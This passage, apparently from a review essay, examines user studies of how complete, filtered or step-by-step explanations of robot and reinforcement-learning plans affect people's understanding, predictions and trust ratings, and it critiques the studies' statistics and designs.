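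In the 2023 study, people saw the robots' original plan, an alternative that would fail, and an explanation of the failure. They then decided whether a third plan would work. In the published example, the alternative fails for the two reasons described earlier: it leaves the fire until too late and sends robot I to the victim alone. The third plan corrects the order but still sends robot I alone. The baseline explanation mentions only the fire, so its readers have good grounds to approve the third plan, even though it would fail. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that people could not answer this question correctly without also being told that robot I cannot go alone.

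The baseline's score of 0.6 out of 4 is well below the average of 2 from guessing randomly between "yes" and "no", though people could also choose "not sure". An incomplete explanation can therefore lead people to predict what will happen less accurately than they would by guessing.

Explaining every failure cannot account for the whole difference, though. Two of the four questions for each method followed a plan with only one failure, so explaining the first failure covered everything. With the baseline, people averaged at most 0.6 correct answers on these two questions, so its explanations also lacked something else. They probably lacked information about cooperation, because the baseline was an adapted single-agent method that could miss the need for a partner. Unlike the 2022 paper, this one reports the correct 87 degrees of freedom for its paired test of 88 people.

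The summaries in the 2025 study had to convey which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. Participants saw a table of robots and tasks, a list of ordering rules derived from the Hasse diagrams, and the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods, but not the diagrams themselves. The baseline showed a graph for each robot, so people had to compare graphs to work out how the robots cooperated. The summaries' advantage over the baseline, 4.25 to 3.1, was smaller than in the other studies but still significant (t = 4.2 with 19 degrees of freedom).

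For the answers with "must" and "may", the differences between the methods were more than two standard deviations on every question type. The "may" conditions did not make people slower, which is encouraging because uncertain conditions give people more to think about. But the scenario had only four robots and four tasks, so the finding can't be extended to the warehouse answer with 153 uncertain features.

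### Longer explanations that did as well or better

The music study by Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately. After each recommended song, participants said why they thought the system had chosen it. Their scores for understanding, from 0 to 10, depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made during the session and in a questionnaire afterwards.

| Soundness | Completeness | Scores for understanding |
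|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the top four |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom |
| High | Low | Among the worst |
| Low | High | Second-highest average |

The two groups with the most complete explanations had the best averages, although the researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise between information and simplicity. These two groups also thought the effort more worthwhile than the other groups did.

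A perfect relevancy filter would produce explanations like those in the third row, which are true but cover only part of the policy. That is a bad sign for filtering, but the comparison is indirect. The score rewarded knowledge of the whole recommender, so people with partial explanations were at a disadvantage. Someone who asks when the UAV rescues the victim doesn't need to understand the whole mission. Each group also had only four or five people.

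Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, varied explanation size more directly. Participants predicted an agent's next move in a maze from a decision tree, a branching diagram of yes-or-no tests that ends in actions. A complete tree gave an action at every endpoint. In a contrastive tree, some endpoints instead indicated that the agent does the same as "Alice", an imaginary player whose simple rule participants had memorised. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten.

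A contrastive tree also filters an explanation, by omitting what the reader already knows, but it brought no measurable benefit. People took about as long with a small contrastive tree as with a complete tree twice its size, and their accuracy did not differ significantly (92% with the contrastive tree, 84% with the complete one). When both trees were large, people were faster with the complete one. One possible reason is that readers of the contrastive tree had to remember Alice's rule and apply it themselves.

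These results apply to explanations that fit on a screen. Narayanan and colleagues expect much larger complete trees to become very hard to follow, which would favour the contrastive ones. They excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the remaining participants were probably better than average at reading such diagrams.

Omitting steps from explanations of a robot's route gave less favourable results in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020). The paper's selective explanations include only critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. In one example, moving east from square 10 leaves an expected distance of about 5.7 squares, while moving south leaves 9.7. The explanation includes a decision if this difference exceeds a chosen threshold, and covers the rest with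 a statement that all other decisions lead to equivalent routes.

One hundred people rated seven kinds of explanation for routes on three maps. They spent less time on the selective explanation than on a list of every move, but gave it lower ratings for understanding and trust. When asked to choose, 57.7% preferred the full list and 26.3% the selective explanation. For a single move, 46% preferred to be told that the move led to the shortest route, while 38% preferred the move stated without a reason.

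People in the study rated their own understanding and were not tested on whether they could predict the robot's moves. The analysis also treats all 2,100 ratings as independent (the reported 2,093 degrees of freedom are 2,100 minus the seven kinds of explanation), although each person gave 21. Still, readers can feel that something is missing from a selection that is correct by the program's measure.

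### Signs of overload

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that extra information has drawbacks. Its laboratory study of 124 people used an agent that had to decide which object to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of the information that most influenced the agent. Another saw bars that divided the agent's expected reward into types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

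At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice before seeing any explanation of it. At the end they described how the agent worked. The group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. The published variance table implies a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where understanding the agent's four basic principles was worth 100.

This understanding took effort, and people who saw the reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only the maps. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the full explanation overwhelmed people in these situations. Some participants had tried to take account of everything they had seen.

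The prediction results are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the four groups were equally good at predicting, each would come last in about three or four of the 14 decisions by chance. At one of the three decisions, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy object with the lowest health. That prediction contradicts the designers' description of the agent, which says it prefers large, healthy targets. People who had learned more about the agent may have failed here because the decision was unusual rather than because they had too much to read.

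The reward bars also showed a flaw in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly objects even when it was attacking an enemy and would not damage them. This was left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight of the 124 people described the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. Someone filtering an explanation of an attack on an enemy fort might well have removed friendly damage as irrelevant.

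A complicated explanation can also overload people so that they neglect an easier and more useful one. In the music study, people with the most truthful explanations of each song consulted the overview of the whole system 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people with the simplest explanations. The first group also expressed about twice as many doubts and requests for more detail as the other participants. Even so, the fullest explanations worked best overall.

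These results depend more on whether the explanation contained the information needed to answer the question than on its length. Missing information accounts for why participants guessed when given the unfiltered rescue rules and scored below chance when given the first-failure explanations. The music study fits this pattern too, because its questions covered the whole system and so favoured the fullest explanations. People need more time and effort to find the relevant part of a longer explanation, and length probably becomes decisive once they stop looking. None of the studies compared an unfiltered explanation containing dozens of clauses with an equally informative short one, which is where a filter should help most.

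### Why ratings can mislead

Ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people can do with an explanation. The charts doubled the number of correct answers, but participants rated them significantly higher than the animations only for completeness. In the 2023 study, participants answered about five times as many questions correctly with the full explanations, but completeness ratings did not differ significantly. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't judge completeness because they didn't know how many failures a plan contained. In general, readers can't notice an omission unless they already know about the missing information.

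Even the four significant differences in that study are less secure than the difference in performance. For understanding and detail, the reported test statistic is Z = −1.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 in a two-sided test and 0.055 in a one-sided test, both above the study's threshold of 0.05.

Participants in the music study could not tell soundness from completeness either. On a 21-point scale, their ratings for the two differed by only 1.5 points on average. The people with simplified but complete explanations gave the three lowest trust scores. They correctly suspected that the explanations were inaccurate, but wrongly believed that the explanations left things out. Every participant had a complete list of the recommender's inputs, but at some point each assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

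In the 2025 study of summaries, Boggess and colleagues asked for ratings after telling participants how many questions they had answered correctly. A good score could make any explanation seem better, so these ratings are not independent evidence of quality. Even so, participants rated the new summaries significantly higher than the baseline only for completeness, perhaps because they were used to flowcharts like those in the baseline.

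People do not consistently prefer short or long explanations. Participants in one study preferred the full list of moves for a robot's route, but *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a study of a property recommendation system, found that people were more comfortable with summaries. The summaries did not help them evaluate the system better. Trust ratings are especially risky because people may trust an explanation most when it hides what they would object to, as the law students did with the bail model.

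### Showing detail in steps

A program can also reduce how much people have to read at once without deleting anything. The property study tested this by giving 32 people either a summary or a detailed explanation of the system's training data, shown either all at once or in steps. They then rated their mental effort and wrote a critique of the system.

| | All at once | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary** | Low effort, shallow critiques | Little benefit from the steps |
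| **Detailed** | High effort, critiques not consistently better than with summaries | Best critiques, with effort similar to the summaries |

The two detailed versions had the same content, so the difference between them comes from the presentation. This makes the study better evidence about overload than a comparison of two explanations with different facts. One participant who saw the details in steps said, "I could just keep going deeper when I wanted to." However, each group had only about eight people, and criticising a recommendation system is a different task from predicting what robots will do. None of these studies tested step-by-step answers about a team of robots.

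For the rescue mission, a program could first show the filtered rule that the UAV and a ground robot must both detect the victim. It could then show whether the fire affects the decision, and finally the features that the filter removed. A co-worker in a hurry could stop after the first step, while an engineer looking for a fault could continue. The filter would then determine what comes first, so a mistake in the engineer's list would delay information instead of hiding it.

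For a large team, the later steps might have to show pairs of states, because the full rule can take too long to compute. People may also never open these steps. In the music study, participants mostly used the explanations of particular songs and artists and rarely used the overview. But half of those who referred to the overview described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues therefore suggest letting people move from a concrete example to the more general explanation behind it.

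Testing the user is another way to choose the next step. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) builds on a method that demonstrates a robot's behaviour in order of increasing difficulty, so that learners aren't overwhelmed. From time to time, the learner predicts what the robot will do in a new situation and sees the correct answer after a mistake. In Narayan's own study, people also corrected wrong demonstrations and explained their reasoning aloud, which helped them remember the policy.

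A program for the rescue team could use the same loop. After giving the short rule, it could show the UAV alone beside the victim and ask what happens next. If the user expects a rescue, the program would explain that the UAV needs a partner. It could then show two robots beside the victim while the fire is burning, if a recording or test run supplies the correct answer. The program would choose which details to add based on the user's wrong predictions, and could include details that the engineer considered irrelevant.
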